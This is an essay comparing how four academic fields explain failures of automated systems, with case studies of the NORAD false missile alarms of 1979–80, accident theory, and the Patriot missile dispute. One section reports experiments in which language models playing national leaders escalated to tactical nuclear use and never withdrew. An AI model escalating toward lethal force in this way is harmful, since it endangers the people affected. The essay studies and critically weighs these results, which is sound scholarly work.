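# How strategic studies, just war ethics, safety engineering and science studies explain failures of automated systems

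## Four fields and what each counts as a failure

An automated system is a machine or program that does a task people once did, such as sorting signals, steering a vehicle or proposing a target, with little or no human action. When such a system contributes to a death or an international crisis, the researchers from several disciplines who investigate often disagree about what went wrong because they mean different things by "failure". Strategic studies is the study of how states use and threaten force, including deterrence, escalation and accidental war. Just war ethics is the philosophical study of when war is justified and what people may do in it. Safety engineering is the design and investigation of systems to prevent losses; together with organisational research on accidents, it forms safety science. Science and technology studies, or STS, is the social study of how people make, judge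 and use technical knowledge and machines. Each field has its own framing, meaning its choice of what counts as the failure, where to look for the causes and what would fix it.

An invented case illustrates how the four fields differ. Two hostile states share a mountain border, where their armies occasionally trade fire. One army has planted 200 sensors that detect body heat and movement, and its software reports every strong detection to the nearest patrol as a possible infiltration. One night a shepherd follows some stray sheep over a ridge and sets off a sensor. A patrol drives out, and a soldier sees a figure carrying something long, which is the shepherd's crook, and shoots the shepherd dead. The sensor and the radio worked, and the soldier followed the standing order.

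### Strategic studies

A strategist would first ask how the government across the border will interpret this shot and what it will do next. In *Should Strategic Studies Survive?*, Richard Betts (1997) places the field between military science, which covers how technology, organisation and tactics win battles, and security studies, which covers everything that bears on the safety of a polity. Strategists study how military means relate to political ends, and their unit of analysis is one state facing another. *Strategic Theory*, an introductory essay published by E-International Relations, emphasises the situation rather than the individuals in it: the incentives, the information, the available choices, and each side's guess about how the other will decide.

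For strategists, the main failure is escalation that a government did not intend. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls escalation deliberate when a state intends it, inadvertent when a state did not expect its action to cross a rival's threshold, and accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act. Suppose the neighbour shells the outpost in reply. The escalation is deliberate if the neighbour's generals had wanted the ridge for years and used the shooting as a pretext. The patrol's government escalated inadvertently if it thought one dead infiltrator was routine and did not expect the neighbour to treat a citizen's death as an attack. The escalation is accidental if a gunner fired without orders.

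Strategists worry about strategic stability, a condition in which no state has a strong incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. An automated system can weaken stability without malfunctioning, so an engineer testing it might report a complete success. SIPRI gives the example of AI that makes conventional weapons better at finding mobile missile launchers and submarines. The better such a system works, the more reason a rival state has to fear for its nuclear forces and to use them early.

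Evidence is persistently scarce. The only nuclear attacks on record were Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where retaliation was impossible, so the theorists of the 1950s relied on deduction and game theory. Betts recalls Alain Enthoven, a civilian analyst at the Pentagon, telling an officer, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Comparative history partly corrected this reliance on theory later in the Cold War. A RAND Corporation study of escalation, summarised in Small Wars Journal (2008), combined historical cases from the First World War to Somalia with two structured exercises in expert judgement, one about a war over Taiwan and one about the collapse of Pakistan's government. At a two-day workshop in Stockholm, SIPRI took diplomats and experts, some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, through three scenarios about military AI. Exercises like these record what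 informed people expect but cannot show how often it would happen.

The usual remedies aim to improve communication and encourage restraint between governments. SIPRI (2026) wants nuclear-armed states to map escalation scenarios systematically and update their tools for managing crises. SIPRI has also recommended transparency and confidence-building measures on national AI programmes, which on the invented border might mean a telephone line between the two commands. Human control over nuclear decisions also has wide support, though SIPRI finds no consensus on what "human control" means.

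### Just war ethics

In just war ethics, a failure is a wrongful harm, and the units of analysis are agents and victims. A just war ethicist would first ask whether someone wronged the shepherd and who must answer for it. Even if a telephone line prevented a war, it might still leave the shepherd's family with nothing. The philosopher Seth Lazar explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* that just war theorists seek a position between realists, some of whom deny that morality applies once fighting starts, and pacifists, who think no plausible morality could license war.

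Lazar sets out three principles for conduct in war. Discrimination requires belligerents to distinguish military objectives from civilians and to intentionally attack only military objectives. Proportionality requires that the harms they foresee but do not intend be in proportion to the military advantage, with both measured against doing nothing about the threat. Necessity requires them to use the least harmful feasible way of meeting the threat. The soldier aimed at the shepherd, so nobody can excuse the death as a side effect. Judging the shot therefore depends on whether the patrol did enough to find out who the figure was. Necessity also counts against the shot if the soldiers could have stayed behind cover and shouted a challenge at little risk.

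People have to make these judgements before they know the outcome. One standard approach is to calculate expected harm by multiplying the harm of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. If nine in ten of the people who set off the sensors are herders, an order to shoot whoever set off the alarm kills an average of 0.9 innocent people per fatal shot, even if each soldier's mistake is honest. So the order would have been just as wrong if the figure had turned out to be a saboteur.

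Ethicists disagree about how much of the surrounding conflict they must judge first. Michael Walzer, whose 1977 book *Just and Unjust Wars* shaped the modern debate, holds that soldiers who respect discrimination and proportionality fight permissibly whatever their side's aims (summarised in Lazar 2017, *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*). Revisionists, led by Jeff McMahan, reject this and hold that an army with no just claim to the ridge may not shoot even real infiltrators there. Philosophers also disagree about whether the same considerations must justify killing in war and outside it, or whether war has features that change the standard. This dispute matters for a border that is only half at war.

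The evidence consists largely of moral judgements about cases, some from military history and some invented. An invented case can isolate one variable and keep political loyalties from influencing the judgement. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, confidence should drop as a case moves away from lived experience, and tidy examples often omit fear and bad information. This caution applies to the shepherd case. As for remedies, some ethicists draft better laws of war and others address the conscience of the person deciding. Other remedies are punishment and reparations, which Frowe (2021), in *The ethics of war*, places under justice after war. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, observe that context and limits on use usually matter more to whether anyone may use a military system than the system itself does; nobody would object to the same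 200 sensors if they were connected to a mountain rescue team.

### Safety engineering

A safety engineer would ask what control was missing that should have kept a patrol from firing at a person nobody had identified. The unit of analysis is the whole system, which here includes the sensors, the software, the patrol, the standing order and the headquarters that wrote it.

Safety engineers try to define their terms exactly. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a manual for analysing hazards, define a loss as an unacceptable loss of anything stakeholders value, such as a life, a mission or a reputation. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss under some conditions, whether or not any part has broken. An accident is an event that causes an unplanned and unacceptable loss. An incident causes minor loss or none, but could have caused a serious one in other circumstances.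 An error is a design flaw or a departure from an intended state. Engineers also use "failure" narrowly, to mean that a component or system cannot perform its intended function. But usage varies. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, accepted most of Nancy Leveson's earlier definitions but used a simple example to argue that her definitions of hazard and risk do not work, and researchers in AI alignment later gave "accident" their own meaning.

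On the border, the hazard is that a patrol engages a person whom nobody has identified. Most nights this causes no loss, because the person runs away or the soldier misses. Leveson and Thomas invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, which here is that a patrol must not engage anyone it has not identified. A further constraint covers the case where the hazard occurs anyway. For instance, an officer must be able to call the patrol off.

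Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) distinguishes safety, the absence of accidents, from reliability, the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. A system can have either property without the other, so the book rejects the assumption, held by many people including engineers, that a system is safe if all its parts work.

Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced brief false signals, which the leg designers expected. The software engineers had been instructed to treat such signals as a sign of touchdown, so their program shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software both met their specifications. Leveson and Thomas add an example from the ferries of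 Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Unreliable behavior can also make a system safer. An operator who ignores a bad procedure is unreliable but may prevent an accident. Reliability and safety can even conflict. For example, a stronger tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and so can do more damage.

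Better parts would not have saved the shepherd. Suppose the specification allows each sensor one false alarm in 1,000 nights. Two hundred sensors that all meet it will still produce 0.2 false alarms a night, or 73 a year. Sensors ten times better would cut that to about seven a year but would not change the order to shoot.

The point is more pressing for software, which does not wear out. Leveson notes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that software causes losses when it does exactly what its developers intended in a setting where that behaviour is unsafe. She therefore treats safety as a matter of controlling what the system does, and preventing breakdowns is only part of that. Her evidence comes from accident investigations and from analyses that engineers can begin before the system is built. She looks for causes on three levels: the events themselves, the conditions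 that produced them, and the weak controls in management and design that let those conditions arise. In the border case, these might be the shot, an alarm message that reads "infiltration" when the sensor has detected only warmth, and a headquarters that never reviews false alarms. The remedy is to redesign how the headquarters works as well as the hardware.

### Science and technology studies

Someone has to decide which losses count before an engineer can look for hazards. SEBoK's *System Safety*, an entry in a systems engineering reference work, quotes a US military standard with a fixed list: death, injury, illness, and damage to equipment, property or the environment. Leveson and Thomas leave the list to stakeholders, and mention management, government regulations and customers as possible sources. Civilians on the other side of a border are unlikely to be consulted.

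STS scholars would first ask who gets to decide that the border system failed, and by what standard. The manufacturer can record a correct detection of a warm moving body, while the army records a regrettable mistake by one soldier and the village records a killing by a machine that should not be there. The unit of analysis is the groups who judge the machine, and STS scholars treat failure as a verdict that those groups have to reach.

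The anthropologists Carroll, Jeevendrampillai and Parkhurst (2018), in *The General Theory of Failure*, describe failure as a social reaction against an outcome more than a historical fact, and as a moral accusation that depends on who holds power over whom. The accompanying book, *The Material Culture of Failure*, includes things that work mechanically as designed but fail socially. Historians have had a similar argument. Gooday, in *Re-writing the "book of blots"*, complains that colleagues call technologies failures without stating their assumptions. Some treat failure as a disease that separates bad machines from good ones, while others treat it as an ordinary stage on the way to success.

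STS scholars can accept that the shepherd is dead whatever anyone decides. But whether the death shows a fault in the sensor, the soldier or the order is a judgement, and the people making it often have careers or contracts at stake. So the field's evidence is the record of how people argued, including test reports, hearings, interviews and the wording of definitions. Its remedies tend to give more people a say in the verdict and to trace responsibility beyond the most visible culprit.

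Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, applies this approach to AI companies' safety policies. Singhal argues that saying a model has "gone rogue" means that it crossed a line people drew, and that another company's policy could permit the same behaviour. Singhal also cites an international engineering standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where what is tolerable depends on society's current values. If this definition is right, engineers already rely on society's judgement, whether or not they study how people reach it.

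### Crossings, and an earlier comparison

These differences are tendencies, and some work crosses between fields. The political scientist Scott Sagan brought organisational sociology into nuclear strategy, and the defence analyst Paul Scharre applied accident theory to autonomous weapons. SIPRI's paper on escalation treats screen layout and the wording of a program's output as possible causes of a nuclear crisis, as an engineer would.

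Research communities within AI differ in similar ways. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) compares three of them and divides failure into two parts: robustness, or how likely a system is to fail, and resiliency, or whether it can fail safely. It describes AI safety researchers as caring mostly about robustness. They fear misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, and if prevention does not work, the only recourse is to switch the system off. Researchers in fair machine learning, who study discrimination by algorithms, expect some failure because ideas like fairness are hard to specify fully. They want people to be able to contest a result, and sometimes to refuse the technology. Engineers of human-in-the-loop autonomy, meaning robots and control systems that work around people, want both robustness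 and resiliency. They estimate the chance that each subsystem fails and the chance that several fail at once, and seek certification that both chances are small.

These research communities match the four fields only partly. Fair machine learning draws some of its members from STS. The autonomy engineers inherit aerospace safety practice, but they add up subsystem failures, which is open to Leveson's objection that a system can fail when no subsystem does, as happened on Mars. AI safety, as Dean and colleagues described it in 2021, looks much like early nuclear strategy in its use of game theory and expert forecasts. They caution that none of these communities' preferences is fixed.

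Their worked example is the consumer drone. The autonomy engineer worries that it will hit someone. The AI safety researcher worries that swarms of drones will act on intentions nobody modelled, and the fairness researcher worries that the police will use drones to watch people. None of them asks what happens if a drone strays over a border and the government there mistakes it for an attack.

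## The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

A government that mistakes something harmless for an attack could start a war that nobody wanted, which strategists call an accidental war. Much of what they know about how such a war might begin comes from 1979 and 1980, when computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, repeatedly gave false warnings of Soviet missiles.

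### What the screens showed

Four US command posts watched for missiles: NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how information reached them. Satellites looked for the heat of rocket motors, and radars separately tracked objects in flight. The main sensors for submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to all four posts. Other sensors sent theirs only to NORAD, which analysed it and sent the results to the other three. An officer at SAC who saw submarine-launched missiles on the NORAD display could therefore check for them on the display of data sent straight from the sensors.

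When something looked odd, duty officers at the four posts held a conference call. If the NORAD commander thought there might be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers, and some forces took steps to survive an attack. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one. Hart and Goldwater, two senators reporting to the Armed Services Committee, counted 3,703 routine calls in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to threat assessment conferences. Two began with real objects, a decaying rocket body and a Soviet training launch, and the other two came from inside NORAD.

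On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. It was a test scenario that had got into the live system, which automatically passed it on to the other posts. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown described the episode in a report to President Carter, which Odom forwarded to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within about a minute, officers noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. In under six minutes they judged the attack spurious. By then the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Ten fighters had also taken off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

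Parts of this story remain unsettled. The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but Hartinger, the general commanding NORAD, wrote that tests could not reproduce the exact failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that nuclear bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated, and the State Department gave NATO allies the same account in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979). Brown had reasons to play the alarm down, but a classified report to the president is better evidence than a retelling 36 years later. The Archive dates Brzezinski's 3 a.m. call, in which an aide reported 2,200 incoming missiles, to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

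The June alarms had a different cause and looked stranger. The counts below come from *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Secretary of Defense Brown to Carter.

| Date in 1980 | SAC | Pentagon | Reserve centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020, for six seconds | none reported | 9,000, equally briefly |
| 3 June | 2, then 200; later 2,020 | 200, then 220 | none reported |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 |

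Nobody acted on 28 May. On 3 June, at about 2.26 a.m. in Washington, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, many more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Even so, within two minutes of the first display, SAC's duty controller sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down. SAC's display then showed land-based missiles, and twelve minutes into the alarm the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and later 220 that had supposedly landed.

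*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a blog post that reconstructs the morning from declassified documents, finds that NORAD declared the sensors clear after about three minutes. Yet about twenty minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference, which led a command aircraft to take off in the Pacific. Hart and Goldwater explain the step as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The blog post calls this explanation far too generous, since people who already believed the data were false could have stopped earlier. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

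The investigators blamed a computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. This does not quite explain the figures of 9,000 missiles and six missiles. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so its officers could not see what they were sending. After 3 June they installed a program to catch the error and ran the system in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on 6 June, the program did not stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

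A safety engineer would focus less on the faulty chip than on the routine line check, which one wrong digit could turn into a warning of nuclear attack. The changes that followed did not require a more reliable chip. NORAD gave the check its own format and installed a display of outgoing messages. SAC's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the crews on any indication of attack, now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first under most conditions.

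### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, offered a general explanation for such events in *Normal Accidents* (1984), based on two properties of systems. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a nuclear plant, for example, a leak in one place may produce a confusing reading somewhere else. An assembly line is simpler, because when one machine stops, the next runs out of work and everyone can see why. The second property, tight coupling, means that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because an enrolment problem can usually wait a few days.

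Perrow assumed that every large system contains small faults. In a complex system, some of these will eventually combine in a way that no designer foresaw, and the operators will at first misread what is happening. Loose coupling gives them time to work it out, but in a tightly coupled system the trouble spreads before they can. Perrow called the result a normal accident because it follows from the system's complexity and tight coupling rather than from a single fault. Such accidents may be rare; "normal" means only that the system's design makes them likely sooner or later. Extra safety devices may not prevent them, because each device adds a part that can interact with the others, as with NORAD's line check, which was itself a safeguard.

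Complexity and coupling also call for opposite kinds of management. In a complex system, the people closest to a problem need discretion, because they must investigate and improvise when the manual does not fit. In a tightly coupled system, there is no time to improvise and one person's departure from the sequence can ruin everyone else's work, so central managers must set the steps in advance and enforce them. Perrow thought that no organisation could do both well, and concluded that societies should give up some technologies, including nuclear weapons.

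SAC's controller on 3 June faced this conflict between following a checklist and using judgement. A submarine-launched missile could arrive within minutes, so SAC had fixed the response beforehand. But the data made no sense, and interpreting them took judgement. Hart and Goldwater doubted that any checklist could cover every scenario. They asked, but did not answer, whether training gave officers the right balance between checklist and judgement.

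Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, thought some organisations had already found the balance. They studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company, and called them high reliability organisations because they ran hazardous technology with very few accidents. They credited this to culture and structure. Leaders put safety first and pay for it. People and equipment have overlapping jobs, so one can catch another's mistake. Constant training gives everyone the same priorities, so leaders can leave decisions to people on the spot. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Staff also rehearse, and they learn from small errors before large ones occur.

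The warning system had several of these features. Its sensors overlapped, and officers disbelieved their screens within minutes. After the November alarm, NORAD planned a separate site for testing software to keep test data out of the live system. It launched no fighters in June, which the National Security Archive takes as a sign that NORAD had learned from the earlier alarm.

Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). US nuclear forces looked like a good case for the Berkeley group because they had money, discipline and intense training, and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. Finding the kinds of incident that Perrow's theory predicts in their records would therefore be strong evidence for his theory. Sagan looked at the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near the Thule radar base in Greenland in 1968,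 and the false warnings of 1979 and 1980.

The records contained many such incidents. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, a guard at an airbase in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, a faulty connection rang the wrong bell, and nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, near the end of the crisis, operators at a radar station in New Jersey were running a test tape of a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They mistook the combination for a real missile heading for Florida and reported it to NORAD.

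Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained this history better, and added a political argument. Officers whose careers are at stake have reasons to blame a chip or a technician, to keep incidents quiet and to report that the system worked, so the organisation learns less than the Berkeley group would expect. The 1962 test tape incident should have been a warning before 1979. Secretary of Defense Brown's June 1980 memorandum, still secret when Sagan wrote, supports his argument. In it, Brown promised to be "brutally honest internally" while making the repairs "with a minimum of publicity".

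*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office, traced the false alarms to procedural errors and software design as well as to the chip. It also found that the wider computer project had run late because four contract offices, only one of them at NORAD, managed eight contractors, and because the Joint Chiefs of Staff imposed standard computers that were inadequate. Such findings do not fit easily into a debate between two theories about how organisations operate their machines, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding has since criticised both for neglecting how militaries buy and develop software.

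### What a near miss proves

Brown found "considerable reassurance" in the November alarm, since people had caught the error and no nuclear forces had moved. Hart and Goldwater wrote of the June alarms that "the total system worked properly", because the human part corrected the electronic part. But four years after its report, the GAO testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser, wrote in a State Department (1979) note that such alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them was disturbing.

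The record is too short to show which of these views is right. If every alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference had the same one-in-ten chance of ending in a nuclear launch, even then four in a row would end harmlessly 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). If the chance were one in 10,000, they would almost always end harmlessly. Someone who at first thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after four harmless alarms, favour the safer one by only about 60 to 40. It would take about 3,000 harmless alarms of this kind to be 95 per cent confident that the chance is below one in 1,000. The 3,703 routine conferences do not count towards that total, because none of them put a possible attack in front of anyone senior.

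Asking which barriers held, and whether they could all have failed together, is more informative. In the November and June alarms, which came from inside NORAD, the decisive barrier was that the sensors showed no missiles, and that depended partly on luck. On 15 March 1980, eleven weeks before the chip caused its first full alert, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a submarine exercise, and one appeared to be on a course that might reach the United States. Had the chip failed that day, officers who checked the NORAD display against the sensors would have found real missiles. Four launches would not have confirmed 200, and the officers might well have worked out that the alarm was false, but they would have needed longer to do so while the crews waited in their aircraft.

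Sagan argued that officers might have been more nervous during a political crisis. Wright similarly notes that relations between the superpowers were fairly calm in November 1979, a month before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The alarms are therefore good evidence that the checks could handle a single fault in a calm period, but weak evidence about two faults in a crisis. They are somewhat better evidence about whether NORAD learned from its faults, and that record is mixed. NORAD fixed the cause of the November alarm, but its first repair in June 1980 failed within three days.

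### From missile warning to machine speed

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, applied this theory to AI in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He defines failure as a loss of effective control, in which a system no longer does what its operator intends. The damage it could do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs before someone can correct it. If a faulty weapon attacks a wrong target every ten seconds and its operator needs three minutes to notice and intervene, it will attack 18 wrong targets. A weapon that waits for approval before each shot will attack one at most, provided the operator spots the first mistake. Scharre also points out that a whole fleet running the same software could fail in the same way at once. Better testing makes accidents less likely, but Scharre agrees with Perrow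 that they are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems over a long enough time.

In war, the enemy also has automated systems. Scharre and others have warned of a "flash war", by analogy with the "flash crash" on the US stock market on 6 May 2010. According to the regulators who investigated the crash, an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program based its rate of selling on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. At one point, the high-speed traders passed 27,000 contracts around in 14 seconds. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. In a flash war, the two sides' automated defences would react to each other in a similar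 loop, and each exchange of fire would trigger the next before any commander understood the first.

The analogy shows how programs that each follow sensible rules can produce a disaster together, but it is less useful for understanding how the disaster ends. The traders shared an exchange that could halt all of them, and officials later cancelled the most absurd trades. Two hostile armies have no shared authority that can halt them both, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. However, a trading firm has to be fast to make money, while a state can choose to make its weapons wait for a human decision. The main dispute is whether it would do so in a crisis.

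In the 1980 alarms, a person following orders sent SAC's crews to their aircraft in under two minutes, so machine speed alone does not explain the hurry. The hurry came from the flight time of missiles and from a war plan that assumed a surprise attack. *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a memorandum Odom wrote days after the June alarms, compared the US plan for nuclear war with the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. Odom wanted forces and a chain of command that could survive an attack, so that the president could respond at a time of his choosing and not in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". Wright also wants to remove the hurry, and argues that the United States should drop the option of launching its missiles on warning because its submarines could retaliate anyway.

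*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a recent essay in the Texas National Security Review, takes seriously the concern that AI will make such pressures worse. There is no large set of real nuclear attacks on which to train a warning program, so developers would have to use simulations. Its users might also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. As an example of someone who resisted this bias, the essay cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 reported a computerised warning of US missiles as a malfunction. Like SIPRI, the essay also raises concerns about AI that finds submarines and mobile missiles. If conventional war speeds up, leaders who fear losing before they can make a decision might allow local commanders to launch nuclear weapons, or might themselves plan to launch on warning.

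But the essay argues that much of this assumes that states will act against their own interests. Militaries want weapons that work, and they test them. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, especially over nuclear weapons, and US policy since 2022 has been to keep a person involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use them. The danger may also change over time. People tend to trust a new technology too much, but later they may trust it too little and leave a good system unused. The essay predicts that states will take the dangerous risks mainly when they doubt that their forces could survive a first strike and hit back, because a state that is sure of its second strike has little reason to hand decisions to a machine.

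Cold War history gives this last claim some support. The Soviet Union feared that a US strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, so it built Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders semi-automatically if contact with the leadership broke off. Accounts differ on how it worked and on whether it was ever fully in service. I would put less weight on the point about wanting systems that work, because an organisation can want a safe system and still not get one. NORAD asked three times, without success, for the computer project's managers to move near its headquarters, and it ended up with a system whose line check could look like a nuclear attack.

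The essay is right that adding AI need not raise the risk, and a model might lower it by comparing every source of data faster than a tired officer could. But the essay's condition is hard to meet because it relies on confidence that submarines can stay hidden, which AI that finds them would undermine.

### Language models in simulated crises

Since no AI system has been involved in a real nuclear decision, some researchers have tested language models in fictional crises. In an early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models each run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. All five sometimes escalated, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

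In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, a larger test of newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for 21 games in total. In every turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, though all-out strikes on cities were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and far more aggressive in games with a deadline.

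That last result is relevant to the argument about time because it suggests that a deadline alone can change how a model behaves. The 95 per cent figure is much less useful because it describes 21 games with one set of rules, in which nuclear use was a listed move and no player faced real consequences. A real leader hears objections from generals and calls from allies, and has a family in the capital. Newer models have also replaced all three that played. Treating the figure as a forecast would require knowing how people behave in the same game, and even that would not show what they would do in a real crisis. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional clash between the United States and China. People and models broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario.

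None of these experiments reproduces the problem officers faced in 1980, which was deciding whether to believe a warning. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* considers how the same morning might have gone if officers had received an AI system's summary of the situation instead of the numbers. Officers distrusted the numbers partly because they kept changing and differed between command posts. A fluent, consistent but mistaken summary would have given them less reason for doubt, and calling NORAD would not have helped if nobody there knew how the system had produced it. Researchers could test this by giving trained officers such summaries alongside raw sensor data that contradict them. Researchers would learn more about accidental war from this test than from another tournament between models.

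### Deaths that escalate nothing

Strategists have studied the false alarms for more than forty years, although they killed nobody. That attention makes sense if the failure that matters is a war between nuclear powers. The same priorities have carried over into AI governance, including a 2025 proposal that states deter their rivals by threatening their AI projects. Scharre does list civilian deaths among the consequences of an accident in his report, but he deliberately leaves questions of moral and legal responsibility to others.

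On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, which carried one of the most advanced automated combat systems of its day, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Iran did not widen the war, and two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. Measured by escalation alone, the shootdown was a smaller failure than the false missile warnings caused by a faulty 46-cent chip in 1980.

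## The dispute over whether Patriot missiles worked in the 1991 Gulf War

In 1979 and 1980, officers who saw false missiles on their screens agreed within the hour that no attack was under way, but people argued far longer about whether the Patriot, an American missile that shoots at aircraft and other missiles, had worked in the 1991 Gulf War. During the war, President George H. W. Bush said the Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 missiles it had faced. Two years later, two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could not find one clear case in which it had destroyed a warhead. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) use the dispute to argue that people have to establish that a system failed before they can explain why, and that establishing the failure can be harder than explaining it.

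Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition began bombing Iraq the following January. Iraq fired Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Saudi Arabia and at Israel, which was not in the war. In *The Golem at Large*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch explain that Iraq hoped to provoke Israel into attacking, because the coalition's Arab members might then have left.

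About 80 Scuds came down in or near the two countries, and Patriot batteries engaged about 44 of them, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by members of an American Physical Society panel. A Patriot explodes near its target and throws out heavy pellets, which can destroy a warhead five to ten metres away. Iraq's engineers had doubled the Scud's range by enlarging its fuel tanks and shrinking its warhead, and the longer missile tended to break up as it fell. The Patriot's radar then had to pick out the warhead from a stream of debris.

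### The falling score

Collins and Pinch collected the early claims about the Patriot. The 70 per cent figure comes from *Operation Desert Storm*, Davis's (1992) testimony to Congress for the GAO. The last figure comes from Sullivan and colleagues.

| Date | Who made the claim | Claimed success | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 1991 | Norman Schwarzkopf, the US commander | 33 of 33 | "destroyed" |
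| 15 February 1991 | President Bush | 41 of 42 | "intercepted" |
| 13 March 1991 | US Army | 45 of 47 | intercepted |
| 25 April 1991 | Raytheon, the manufacturer | 90% over Saudi Arabia, 50% over Israel | destroyed |
| February 1992 | The Army's Patriot project manager | about 70% | warhead destroyed, disabled or diverted from a protected area |
| April 1992 | US Army, revised | 59% | warhead destroyed, weakened or diverted |

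Wording accounts for some of the fall. Most listeners probably took "intercepted" to mean that the Scud had been destroyed, but Collins and Pinch observe that "interception says nothing about destruction, damage, or diversion" (reproduced in *September 19th*, a set of course notes by Toscano, 2022).

The early evidence was also poor. A battery's computer reported a "probable kill" whenever a Patriot exploded near the target's predicted position. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992) found that the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the pellets were likely to work, and that crews had fired at least 45 per cent of their 158 Patriots at debris or false targets. Davis reported that some crews claimed to have destroyed more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

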